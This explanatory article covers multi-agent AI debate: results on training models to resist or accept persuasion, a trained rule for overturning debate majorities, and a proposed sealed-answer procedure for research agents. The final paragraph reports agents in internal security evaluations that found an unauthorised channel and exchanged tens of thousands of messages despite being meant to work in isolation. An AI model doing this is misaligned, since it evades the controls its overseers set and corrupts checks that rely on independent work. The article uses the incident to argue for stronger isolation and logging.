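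Making agents resist all changes of answer equally shrinks the net effect of discussion, whether that effect is good or bad. Suppose a discussion produces 16 beneficial flips and 10 harmful ones, a net gain of six right answers. If the agents resist half of the changes of each kind, eight beneficial flips and five harmful ones remain, and the net gain falls to three. If the harmful flips had outnumbered the beneficial ones, the same resistance would have halved the net loss. Agents that never change their answers produce the same result as a vote without discussion, but with the extra work of reading each other's answers.

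In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained one version of Llama 3.1 70B only to resist persuasion, and another on an equal mix of cases in which it should resist and cases in which it should give in. They then asked the models trivia questions and challenged every answer, right or wrong.

| Version of the model | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after |
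|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Trained only to resist | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Trained to resist and accept | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The model that had learned only to resist kept its answers, but it was much less accurate to begin with, and its results varied widely between training runs. It also did poorly on a test in which half of the challenges were corrections. Balanced training also helped when the model worked with a weaker one. Before training, the pair's accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which model spoke first. Training largely removed this difference and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. The trained model switched when it found the other answer more plausible than its own, which is sensible but offers no protection against an error that both models find plausible.

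### Overturning a majority after the debate

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the debate run as usual and corrects the vote afterwards. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions without seeing each other's answers, then debated for two rounds. After the debate they were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of them (25.5%). A rule for overturning majorities therefore has to be selective, because it raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

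One rule for when to side with a dissenter over the majority uses 22 features of the debate record, such as how often agents changed their answers, how much support each side received, and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. A statistical model made of many small decision trees uses them to estimate the probability that the dissenter is right. The rule overturns the majority only if that probability exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 depending on the benchmark.

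| Who decides | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained rule | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4o, after reading the whole debate | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Always the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |

He and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's failure to blind spots that it shares with the debaters. But GPT-4o seems to have had some ability to pick out correct dissenters, because the dissenter was right in 42.7% of the cases it overturned, well above the base rate of 25.5%. It also intervened in 164 cases, compared with 48 for the trained rule. Requiring high confidence from GPT-4o before it intervened might have turned its loss into a gain, but the researchers did not test this.

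The trained rule has a modest effect. It corrected 39 of about 450 wrong majorities, and in about 275 of the others no agent ended with the right answer. The researchers also chose each benchmark's threshold using the same questions on which they scored the rule, which inflates the result. With the best single threshold for all benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. The rule also needs a dissenter, so it cannot help once a debate has made the agents unanimous.

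### A sealed-answer procedure for research agents

These remedies and the evidence from earlier sections suggest a procedure for teams that check research findings, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents analyse the raw data separately | Mistakes that one agent makes stay with that agent | Repeated work without shared shortcuts |
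| Software seals each result, with the choices behind it | What each agent concluded before reading any peer | Storage, and some writing by the agents |
| Software counts how many results agree | The warning that a split gives | Very little |
| A supervisor tests splits against outside evidence | The chance for that evidence to change the result | A new test, measurement or look at the data |
| Agents briefly discuss what is still unsettled | Arguments and facts that only one agent has | Tokens, and the independence of those who take part |
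| New agents, which have seen none of this, repeat the analysis | A check on whatever the group agreed | Another full analysis |

The sealed record needs to include the agents' choices because a supervisor can't see from a number alone where two analyses diverged. If two analysts record "all weights in kilograms" and the third records "one hospital in pounds", the supervisor knows to plot the weight column. The outside test comes before the discussion because Shu's panel of code judges had no close votes left after discussion for a test to change.

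In the example from the previous section, where each of three analysts notices the faulty units 30% of the time, their sealed results split on 63% of the datasets. If the supervisor settles every split correctly by looking at the raw weights, the team is right on 65.7% of all datasets. Sending every unanimous result to two new analysts raises this to 83.2% and increases the average number of analyses from 3 to 3.74. These figures assume that the analysts overlook the problem independently. If every copy of a model misses the same problem, adding copies doesn't help, and the supervisor needs a different model or a person. Assigning different research directions at the start may help too, though mixed teams still share many errors.

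The new agents should redo the analysis, not just review the conclusion. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents whether they accepted a debate's final answer, agents that could read the discussion challenged it less often (60% less on one set of questions). Letting agents challenge the answer did not improve accuracy, whatever information they had.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes something similar for agents that review research. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, from different model families. The journal would record each reviewer's assessment before the reviewers see one another's, and note which model wrote it so that people can trace shared errors. Törnberg presents this as a principle to test and suggests comparing matched groups of agents under different rules, for example on manuscripts with known errors.

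The paper also describes an incident that shows why the first step takes more than an instruction to work alone. In July 2026, OpenAI intended about 1,200 agents in its internal security evaluations to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The software has to block shared channels and log what each agent reads. Otherwise, several matching sealed answers may all come from one agent's work.
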